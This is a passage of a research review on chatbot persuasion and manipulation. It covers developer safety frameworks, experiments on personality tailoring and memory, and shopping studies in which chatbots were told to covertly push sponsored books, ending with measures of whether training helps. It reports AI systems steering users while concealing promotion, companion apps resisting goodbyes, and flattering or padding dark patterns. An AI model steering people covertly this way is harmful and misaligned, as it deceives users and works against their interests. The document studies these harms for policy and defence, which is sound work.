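Figueroa would go further and ban undisclosed promotion in companion conversations. He argues that the economic damage looks trivial in a single case but becomes serious at scale. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Under a flat ban, authorities would not have to measure distortion or harm to any individual, but they would still have to decide whether lines such as "I'd be heartbroken to lose you" count as advertising.

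### What developers have promised

Developers can act before any authority does, and some have added manipulation to the risks their safety policies cover. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches such a level when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level "exploratory" and has developed tests for it with human participants, including the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

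The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The threshold therefore concerns severe, large-scale harm, and a chatbot could mislead Pavel while staying far below it.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The first version tracked persuasion as a risk category, rated from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three other areas. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

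The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of risks for further research. He had considered its inclusion one of the first version's strengths. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

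The change is partly defensible. A policy that applies only when a model becomes catastrophically persuasive would not help Pavel, whereas ordinary product rules might. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles for the company's own products, such as being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow them without requiring it. If Pavel's companion ran on an OpenAI model, its maker would still be subject to OpenAI's usage policies but could decline to adopt the principles.

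Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta have also referred to manipulation or related concepts in their public documents. Companies can withdraw such promises, which is their main weakness. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google added manipulation to its own.

### What people who favour training reply

Supporters of training reply that law is slow. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide. According to Figueroa, the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits. After fifteen months, other companies still had no judgment in the case to guide them, and the models had changed several times. Researchers can show a 90-second video to a million people in much less time.

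Another reply is that company policies do not bind people who run openly released models on their own computers. These people can write their own instructions and retrain the model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they made open-source models more persuasive. The AI Act still applies to a business that uses such a model on customers in the EU. But swindlers who ignore fraud laws are unlikely to obey a ban on manipulation.

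They also argue that a ban can't be enforced against influence that nobody detects, because people who don't know that a chatbot steered them have no reason to complain. This is true, but the objection applies equally to training, since a person who doesn't notice a tactic can't use what she has learned about it.

Investigators are better placed than users to detect manipulation because they can compare many conversations. De Freitas and colleagues tested each companion app 200 times to measure how often it resisted goodbyes, while a single user would have seen only one odd reply. An authority that can also read a company's instructions to its chatbot may discover a hidden aim that even a skilled customer could not detect. Investigators lose this advantage when the chatbot belongs to an anonymous fraudster, and training may then be people's only protection.

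### Whether the two compete or add up

The two approaches can compete for money and attention. Chater and Loewenstein believe this has happened in other areas of policy, and they speak from experience as former supporters of individual remedies. But their judgement is about how researchers and governments have behaved, and it doesn't imply that a person who takes a lesson benefits less from a law.

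Design and training probably protect people better together than either does alone, because each works where the other is weak. The evidence is indirect. In the tests of companion apps, Flourish never tried to keep users who said goodbye, whereas the YouTube training videos made people only slightly better at recognising a manipulation technique. These results measure different things, but they suggest relying mainly on design wherever an authority can hold a company responsible, and on training elsewhere.

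Training can also help authorities enforce the law, because they depend partly on complaints and people can complain only about manipulation they recognise. Some training itself uses manipulation, but the Commission says that Article 5 does not forbid simulated phishing messages that briefly manipulate people to teach them about security, provided they cause no significant harm. The same reasoning should allow a game in which learners practise resisting a manipulative chatbot.

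A direct test would randomly give people either a lesson in resisting manipulation or no lesson, then have them shop for several weeks with either a restricted chatbot or one that is free to manipulate them. Afterwards, everyone would use a new, unrestricted chatbot. This last step matters because good rules could leave people less able to resist manipulation. McGuire thought that people who never hear their beliefs attacked are poorly prepared to defend them, and shoppers who have seen only real deadlines may be just as unprepared for a false one.

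## How much tailoring to the individual adds

Knowing a lot about someone should make a chatbot far more persuasive if it persuades by finding that person's weak spots, but should matter much less if it persuades mainly by supplying information. Burtell and Woodside wrote in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier". Experiments since then have mostly found small gains from tailoring or none, though few of them gave the AI much information about the people it was trying to persuade.

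### How tailoring could work

The persuader infers something about a person, for example that she is outgoing, then writes an appeal to match. The usual explanation of why this should help, given in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, is that a matching message seems more relevant and makes people relate it to themselves. They may then read it more closely, or look less hard for objections.

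Computers could infer people's traits well before chatbots arrived. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that estimated traits from Facebook likes, profile pictures and card spending. Someone still had to write a separate message for each type of person, which was slow, but language models can now write those messages.

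Tailoring can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot wants Ruth, a retired nurse, to support a new tram line.

- Demographics: it knows that she is 67, so it mentions free travel for pensioners.
- Personality: it infers that she is cautious, so it stresses how safe trams are.
- Stated reasons: she has written that she dreads the roadworks, so it begins with those.
- Replies in the conversation: she says that the bus is good enough, and it compares the tram with her bus.

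Every chatbot adapts to what users type, even if it has no other information about them. The "untailored" chatbot in an experiment is therefore already somewhat tailored, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding a profile. Some of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations over fixed messages may come from adapting to people's replies, although a conversation also lets the model present more facts.

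### Messages that match a personality

Matz and colleagues first had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". They asked 120 people which advertisement in each pair was more effective, and gave them a personality test. More extraverted people tended to favour the extraverted version. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The effects were smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people. Telling some of them that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities made no detectable difference.

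Results on other topics were more mixed. With advertisements for trainers, matching the message to people's openness or extraversion worked, but matching it to their conscientiousness no longer did. Messages about exercise did no better when they matched people's tendency to pursue gains or avoid losses. Appeals for climate action did better when they matched how much people cared about loyalty, fairness or authority, but matching on purity or care for others did not help.

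The researchers also asked people what they would pay for the phone, since people may prefer an advertisement without wanting to buy the product. When participants saw several advertisements in turn, those one standard deviation more extraverted (a typical difference between people) offered $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement. In a stricter test, registered in advance, 320 people saw just one phone advertisement and one political speech. Matching messages again got better ratings, but they did not detectably increase what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

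*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar pattern for real political advertisements from Facebook. The outcome was again participants' ratings of the message. In samples of 440 and 804 people, they rated advertisements as more persuasive when the text matched their own openness to experience.

Not all early studies of political messages found that tailoring made them more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) lists Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) among the studies that found no effect of personalisation.

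### Debates with GPT-4

The most quoted evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people in the United States held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. The researchers gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They also told GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

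The baseline was debates between two people without personal data. Compared with that baseline, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the data to human opponents did not make them detectably more persuasive.

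The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Some readers have taken it for the effect of personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, describes it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and cites it as a reason to personalise the messages of every model it tests.

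Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without them. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they explain that they had made a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. With only 150 debates in each group, the experiment can't establish whether the data helped a lot or not at all.

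### What an 81% increase means

Odds also make effects sound larger than they are. Suppose 20 in every 100 people would end up agreeing with GPT-4 if it had no data about them. The odds of agreeing would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and raising them by 48.7% gives 0.372. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a share of people, which is 0.372 ÷ 1.372, or 27%. So giving GPT-4 the data would persuade 7 more people in every 100. The confidence interval runs from slightly under 20 in every 100 to 36. If only 5 in 100 would have agreed without the data, the same increase in odds would add about 2 people.

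The 81.2% increase in odds also looks smaller as a number of people. It would turn 20 people in 100 into 31, and part of that gain comes from debating a machine instead of a person. Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This restates the 81.2% result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. If half of all comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 32 of 100 and the human in 18.

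In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human did, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. That is a respectable effect, but few people would guess its size from the 81% figure.

### A larger test

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect much smaller effects. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

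- Instructions: the model received the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
- Training on examples: the model learned from earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal information. This covered ratings and explanations plus nine other items, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
- Choosing replies: the second model, which picked the most promising reply at each turn, also received this information.

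On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. Simply telling a model to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, so personal information added about a twentieth of that. The effect is probably real, and a campaign that already had the data might use it because it would cost almost nothing. But the gain is small, and telling models to use facts added about five times as much.

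This result is consistent with Salvi and colleagues, whose wide confidence interval includes an effect this small. But it makes the upper half of their interval look unlikely, at least for political opinions and this kind of data. The gain may be small partly because people say what they think during a conversation. After a few exchanges, the model without a profile probably had much of the information that the other model had from the start.

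### Why the results differ

Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people, and how much it seems to help depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a campaign has two arguments for a new hospital, and half of the voters are young. The argument about jobs moves young voters by 9 points and older voters by 7. The argument about waiting times moves young voters by 8 points and older voters by 10.

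| What the campaign sends | Young voters | Older voters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better argument for each group | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| The worse argument for each group | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Waiting times to everyone | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Tailored messages, with a quarter of each group misclassified | 8.75 | 9.25 | 9 |

Tailored messages beat mismatched ones by 2 points but beat the best single message by only half a point. If the campaign's data are wrong about a quarter of the voters, tailoring works no better than sending everyone the same message.

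Matz and colleagues mostly compared messages tailored to different personalities with each other, not with generic messages. This favours tailoring, because a mismatched message can do worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports two studies that compared personalised appeals for donations with generic ones. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies, but correctly personalised appeals did better in only one. An advertiser may therefore lose more by sending an extravert a message meant for introverts than he would gain by sending the right one.

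Some studies had no untailored chatbot for comparison, and *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how this can mislead. In three of Lin and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, every chatbot tailored its answers to people's stated preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalisation, the difference between the groups was not significant. It is similarly unclear how much tailoring contributed in Costello and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories, because the chatbot tailored its replies to every believer.

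Clumsy tailoring can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues had 407 British adults read an expert assessment of flood barriers for an imaginary city and then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used the same arguments with everyone. For some, it added analogies from their job or hobby, with the words "Let me explain it based on your background". When its tone was neutral, the analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. When it also used praise and emojis, it was about as persuasive as the plain assistant.

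The researchers suggest that the analogies either diluted the arguments, since a comparison with gardening is not evidence about flood risk, or made the intent to persuade more obvious. They tested tailored wording rather than tailored arguments, and a subtler assistant might have been more persuasive.

The budget study also shows why the choice of outcome matters. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the assistants. Matz and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their strictest test, where tailoring improved ratings of the messages but not what people would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies of charity appeals in which changing a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. Tailoring is therefore likely to look more effective in studies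 that measure ratings than in those that measure beliefs or money.

Pooling the studies can't yet show how much tailoring to the individual adds, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

### When the model remembers

A form with six boxes gives much less information about someone than knowing them would, but popular chatbots now keep notes on past conversations. Users may have little say in what goes into those notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined records donated by 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had far more control over its memory than the users did.

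In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's memory over five days. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing relationships with the chatbot. It remembered nothing for one group, had summaries of earlier sessions for another, and had a profile from a long questionnaire for a third. People in the second and third groups clearly noticed the personalisation. But they felt no closer to the chatbot than the first group did, and closeness grew at about the same rate in all three.

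After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The gap narrowed over the week, especially in the questionnaire group.

At the end, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object to participants, some of them impossible. Personalisation did not make people accept more of the impossible ideas. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones than the group without personalisation, and the rate at which its members revealed personal details also grew faster over the week. Both findings come from exploratory analyses without a correction for multiple comparisons, so they could be due to chance. If they hold up, memory could be self-reinforcing, because people who reveal more give the chatbot more to remember.

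This is only partly reassuring, because the chatbot was giving advice and the researchers did not measure whether it could change anyone's beliefs. A system built to persuade would use its memory differently. *MERIT* (2026) describes one for conversations with the same person over several years. It records what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the person seems, which strategies have worked on them and how they negotiate. Keeping such detailed records does not mean the system can persuade real people.

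### What remains untested

None of these experiments followed people through months of conversations with a persuader that remembered them, or gave a persuader the private information that people confide to chatbots, such as debts, illnesses or doubts about a marriage. Salvi and colleagues expect richer psychological data to produce stronger effects. That is plausible, but Matz and colleagues' mixed results with personality data offer little support for it.

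The samples also consisted mainly of ordinary survey participants. Tailoring could have an average effect near zero and still have a large effect on people who are lonely, ill or in debt. For them, personal data may be more useful for choosing when to send a message than for wording it. A lender, for example, gains more from knowing that someone has just missed a rent payment than that she is an introvert.

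To settle the dispute, researchers could recruit people who had used an assistant with memory for at least six months and agreed to share its notes about them. A chatbot would then try to persuade each person using the notes about them, notes about a stranger, or no notes. Including a stranger's notes would show whether accurate knowledge matters or sounding personal is enough. All three versions of the chatbot should have the same facts about the topic and write replies of similar length, and none should say that it is tailoring its replies.

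The researchers would measure beliefs and a choice that costs money, immediately and again after several months of further conversations. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take roughly 6,300 people in each group, if individual changes in opinion typically vary by about 20 points. The study should also include enough vulnerable people to analyse separately, and the chatbot should try to persuade them to do something that is good for them, such as booking an overdue dental check-up. If using notes about the person added less than a point in every subgroup, fears about tailoring would be largely misplaced. A large gain among lonely or indebted people would justify strict limits on what a chatbot may remember about them, even if the average effect were small.

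## Whether people notice being steered, and whether noticing protects them

Even a chatbot that knows a great deal about people would have less power over them if they could see what it was doing and refuse to go along. Much training assumes that they can. The inoculation videos, for instance, teach people to recognise a technique in the hope that they will then resist it. This works only if people notice the manipulation and act differently as a result. Shopping experiments can test both, because the researchers know which product the chatbot is promoting and can see what people choose.

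### A bookshop with secret sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports such an experiment. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States picked from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive the book they chose. Most did not know that a fifth of the books they saw, selected at random, counted as sponsored.

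One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked with one of four chatbots, which showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored:

- The neutral chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- The persuading chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never admit it.
- The labelled chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label.
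- The concealing chatbot had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion.

Each participant's chatbot ran on one of five models, picked at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
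| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books first made little difference. Active persuasion had a large effect, with people picking a sponsored book from 48% of the time with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, though the differences between models could be due to chance.

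The warning and label together lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could also be chance. The labelled and concealing chatbots were tested in a separate study about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with the persuading chatbot are slightly less reliable than if the researchers had assigned everyone at the same time.

### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes then saw all the books from their session and ticked the ones they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

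Scores were low mostly because of the first question. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported bias, but 80.1% of the books those people ticked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average score of 17.9%. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but only about 24% of the books they ticked were sponsored, hardly better than guessing, so some people apparently suspect bias whatever they are shown. Among people who used the concealing chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, which was not detectably more than on the search page.

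The score probably understates how much people noticed. Users of the labelled chatbot were warned and saw the word "Sponsored" on the screen, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed bias. Many of the rest presumably saw the label but didn't regard an announced promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues write that nearly two in three of these participants failed to identify the promoted books. But most of those people had said they noticed no bias, so they were never asked to pick out the books. It would have been better to ask everyone which books the shop was promoting.

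### Why concealment made the chatbot less persuasive

About 20 fewer people in every 100 chose a sponsored book with the concealing chatbot than with the persuading one. To find out why, the researchers used three language models to identify the tactics in each book description, after checking the models' judgements against those of two people.

The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books extravagantly almost every time and often linked them to the reader's tastes. It made the other books less appealing by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

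The concealing chatbot used the same tactics less strongly. The difference in length fell to 29 words. The gap in how often the chatbot linked a book to the reader's tastes fell from 65 to 33 percentage points, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. These and other differences in tactics and wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the drop in persuasion. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. The researchers had also told the concealing chatbot to keep its descriptions similar in length, which ruled out part of what worked.

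Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them predicted success better than any form of praise, though extravagant praise was so common that its effect was hard to measure. This helps explain the trade-off, because the contrast between one glowing description and four dull ones makes people want the promoted book but also reveals the promotion. A company that fears complaints could still accept the loss in persuasion, since the concealing chatbot got 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than the neutral one did, and few of them suspected anything.

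### What people choose after they notice

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) looked separately at the choices of participants who noticed the steering. They had 528 people in Britain spend up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then say which they would buy. The assistant had instructions to steer half of them towards each novel without lying. Participants knew that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

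Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those people named the right book. The other 39% of participants missed the steering, even though they had only two books to choose from and knew whom the assistant worked for. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the share choosing a given novel by about 36 percentage points. The experiment had no group without steering, so it can't show how far either version moved people from what they would have chosen on their own.

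People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the promoted novel. The effect seemed stronger among those who had not noticed, so noticing may have helped a little, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the steering. Someone who already prefers *Norwegian Wood* may see nothing odd in an assistant that recommends it, while someone who prefers the other novel hears repeated objections to her choice. She is more likely both to notice the steering and to resist it, but she may resist because of her original preference rather than because she noticed.

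The labelled chatbot allows a rough estimate that avoids this problem. About 18 more people in every 100 reported bias with it than with the persuading chatbot, and about 6 fewer chose a sponsored book. If the warning and label worked only by making people notice the bias, roughly a third of those they alerted resisted because of it. The margin of error is wide, from 13 fewer people choosing a sponsored book to 1 more, so the true share could be anywhere from none to about 70%. The result is therefore compatible with substantial protection for those who notice, although it is often read as showing that disclosure is useless.

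### From noticing to objecting

A person who notices a tactic has to decide what to make of it before resisting it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this step by interviewing 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each of eleven short scenarios, participants read two replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, and said whether either felt manipulative.

Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a chatbot that answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending particular products. Only 17 objected to excessive flattery, and 19 to an answer padded with unnecessary text. The overall recognition rate is uncertain because the paper reports both that participants recognised the dark pattern in 82.9% of cases and that they recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11, or 68%.

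Some people noticed the behaviour but interpreted it favourably. When the chatbot in one scenario congratulated a user on giving up his medication, one participant called its reply "heart-warming". Others approved of a dark pattern because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Most people said they would resist behaviour they considered deceptive or against their interests, but nobody had to actually do so.

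People in the interviews usually recognized product placement, but only 22.3% of readers who used the persuading chatbot reported that it was biased. The interviewees could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one, and the user in their scenario hadn't asked for products. The readers had asked for recommendations and had no unbiased version to compare. People almost never have such a comparison outside experiments, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

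A study that measures only recognition or only choices can't show at which step protection fails. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests on-screen alerts, therefore separately records whether people flag a suspicious message, whether they comply with it, and how much manipulation they think there was.

### Who is more susceptible

Early work on susceptibility did not separate noticing manipulation from resisting it. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) had people play a quiz modelled on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* with hints from Meta's Llama 2. Players knew that some hints were misleading. They played 266 games at an event attended mainly by high-school students and 48 at a machine learning conference.

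Players chose the suggested answer after 459 of 1,373 false hints, or 33%. Some of these choices may have been chance, since a player who ignored the hint and guessed would still pick the suggested answer a quarter of the time. Clearer evidence is that when players had already given the right answer before a false hint appeared, they switched to the wrong one about 17% of the time.

Age, gender and education made no detectable difference, and the conference group was not detectably better at rejecting false hints. But players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints during the game were more likely to follow a false one. The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game exploited the same tendency. Wilczyński and colleagues, however, counted any answer other than the suggested one as detecting manipulation, so their measure includes players who simply knew the answer.

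Later studies have also found little connection between people's general characteristics and how well they recognise or resist steering. Werner and colleagues found that steering worked about equally well regardless of people's age, gender, education or employment. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were not consistently better at recognising dark patterns, although 34 people are too few to rule out a difference. Having met a similar problem before seemed to help more. One participant spotted invented references because ChatGPT had given her false ones before.

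Other research gives some reason to expect differences between people. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz on ordinary websites, in which less educated people were more susceptible to subtle dark patterns. Knowing about the subject being discussed may protect people better than knowing about AI, because it lets them judge what the chatbot says even when they haven't noticed it steering them. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, where the AI's lead was smaller among better-informed people.

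### Why people go along with what they have noticed

Some people who notice steering may go along with it because the offer is good. Werner and colleagues chose two novels by the same author with similar prices and ratings. A shopper who realises that the assistant is pushing *Kafka on the Shore* learns something about the seller, but has no new reason to think the book is bad. If this is the main reason people go along with steering they notice, they should resist much more often when the promoted product is clearly worse.

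The tactic may also have influenced someone before she begins to doubt it. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune influenced even people who had watched it spin. Someone who knows she should correct for an influence may not know by how much. The persuading chatbot also said so little about the other books that a reader could discount its praise for the sponsored one and still have no reason to want any of the others. Besides suspicion, she would need better descriptions of them.

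Resisting also takes effort. A reader who distrusts a recommendation has to ask about the other books or start a new search, and few people would do much of that for a free e-book. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up online, which made checking harder than it might have been at home.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured noticing. In both experiments, they asked about it only after people had chosen. Some people may have worked out what was going on only when the question made them look back over the conversation, which was too late to resist. This may have been especially likely in Werner and colleagues' experiment, where people could win £2 for the right answer.

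These explanations call for different remedies. Lessons in recognising tactics would do little for a shopper who already recognises them but lacks information about the alternatives. A button that shows neutral descriptions of every product might help her more. If the main obstacle is effort, the shop could make it easier to switch. If people accept steering because they like the result, they may not need protection.

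### Whether a sponsored book does any harm

One objection is that readers who choose a sponsored book and like it have lost nothing. Salvi and colleagues have some evidence for this. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. About 38% kept the book after talking with the persuading chatbot and 33% after using the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were also about equally confident in both cases that the book suited them.

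The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, including the one that had seen labels. It fell by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page. Of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book after using the persuading chatbot, 26 switched to the dollar. Another 5 people switched from the dollar to the book.

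Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot had created genuine conviction seems too strong, because in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The result does suggest that people valued steered choices about as much as other choices. But they could not exchange the sponsored book for another one, so some who preferred their book to a dollar may still have liked a different book better.

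The objection is largely right about this experiment, where a slightly worse choice would mean a few dull evenings for a reader. It is weaker as a defence of the method, which doesn't require the promoted product to be good. The computer picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better suited to readers than the rest, yet the chatbot got most people to choose one. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, agents with hidden aims made people prefer options designed to be worse for them. The persuading chatbot also weakened people's ability to compare books by describing most of them badly. This is process harm in El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, whether or not readers enjoyed the book they chose.

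Hiding an aim is not a reliable sign of harm either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective they don't know about. By that definition, the labelled chatbot did not manipulate anyone, although it swayed nearly as many people as the persuading one and used almost the same tactics. A chatbot could also hide an aim that serves its users well. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) calls for judging persuasive power alongside transparency, users' interests and whether users have a meaningful choice. This is sensible but requires a way to measure those interests.

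### Telling harmful steering from helpful advice

Helpful advice moves people towards what suits them, whoever is paying, while steering moves them towards whatever the seller promotes. Steering is harmful when it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. To tell helpful advice from steering, researchers need to know how good each option is for each person and to vary which option the chatbot promotes.

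This is easiest with products whose cost anyone can calculate. Suppose researchers know what each household would pay on four electricity tariffs and randomly assign people to different chatbots. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the chatbot promotes | Average yearly bill on the tariff people choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £960 |
| The cheapest tariff | £920 |
| The dearest tariff | £1,040 |
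| The dearest tariff, after telling users which one it promotes | £980 |

The first chatbot in the table is the baseline. Promoting the cheapest tariff saves people £40 a year, so this steering helps them. Promoting the most expensive one costs them £80, but telling them about the promotion beforehand cuts the loss to £20, a reduction of three quarters. The researchers decide at random whom to tell, so the comparison isn't skewed by people who notice the promotion themselves, who may have had different preferences from the start.

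Taste is harder to measure, since nobody can calculate which novel someone will enjoy. A day later, researchers could show each reader equally full descriptions of all the books from her session and let her exchange hers for free. Some people would swap after any conversation, so researchers would need to compare the swap rate after a persuading chatbot with the rate after a neutral one. If 35% swapped after the persuading chatbot and 15% after the neutral one, the steering would have left about 20 people in every 100 with a book they would rather exchange. If the rates were the same, the objection that nobody had lost anything would be much more convincing.

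## Whether training sharpens judgement or only spreads doubt, and how long it lasts

If people believe fewer false claims after a lesson in resisting misinformation, they may have become better at telling truth from falsehood, or they may just believe less of what they read. Most experiments on this question have used headlines and social media posts rather than chatbots.

### Separating judgement from doubt

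Signal detection theory distinguishes sharper judgement from more general doubt. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator could catch more enemy planes by reading the screen better, or just by reporting more blips as planes, which also raised more false alarms.

Applied to news, the theory assumes that every claim gives a reader some impression of how true it is. True claims seem truer on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reader accepts any claim that passes her threshold. Sensitivity measures how well her impressions separate true claims from false ones. Response bias measures how ready she is to believe or doubt claims in general. If H is the share of true claims she accepts and F is the share of false claims she accepts, then:

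- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] ÷ [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52. A d′ of 0 means the reader is guessing. B″D runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. The table shows both measures for an invented reader who takes one of two courses.

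| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (B″D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.60 |
| After course A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.26 |
| After course B | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Both courses reduce her belief in false claims by the same amount, so a test using only false claims would show no difference between them. Only course A makes her better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, while course B makes her reject more of both. She accepts fewer claims in total after either course, so her response bias moves towards doubt in both cases. A shift towards doubt is therefore worrying mainly when sensitivity hasn't improved.

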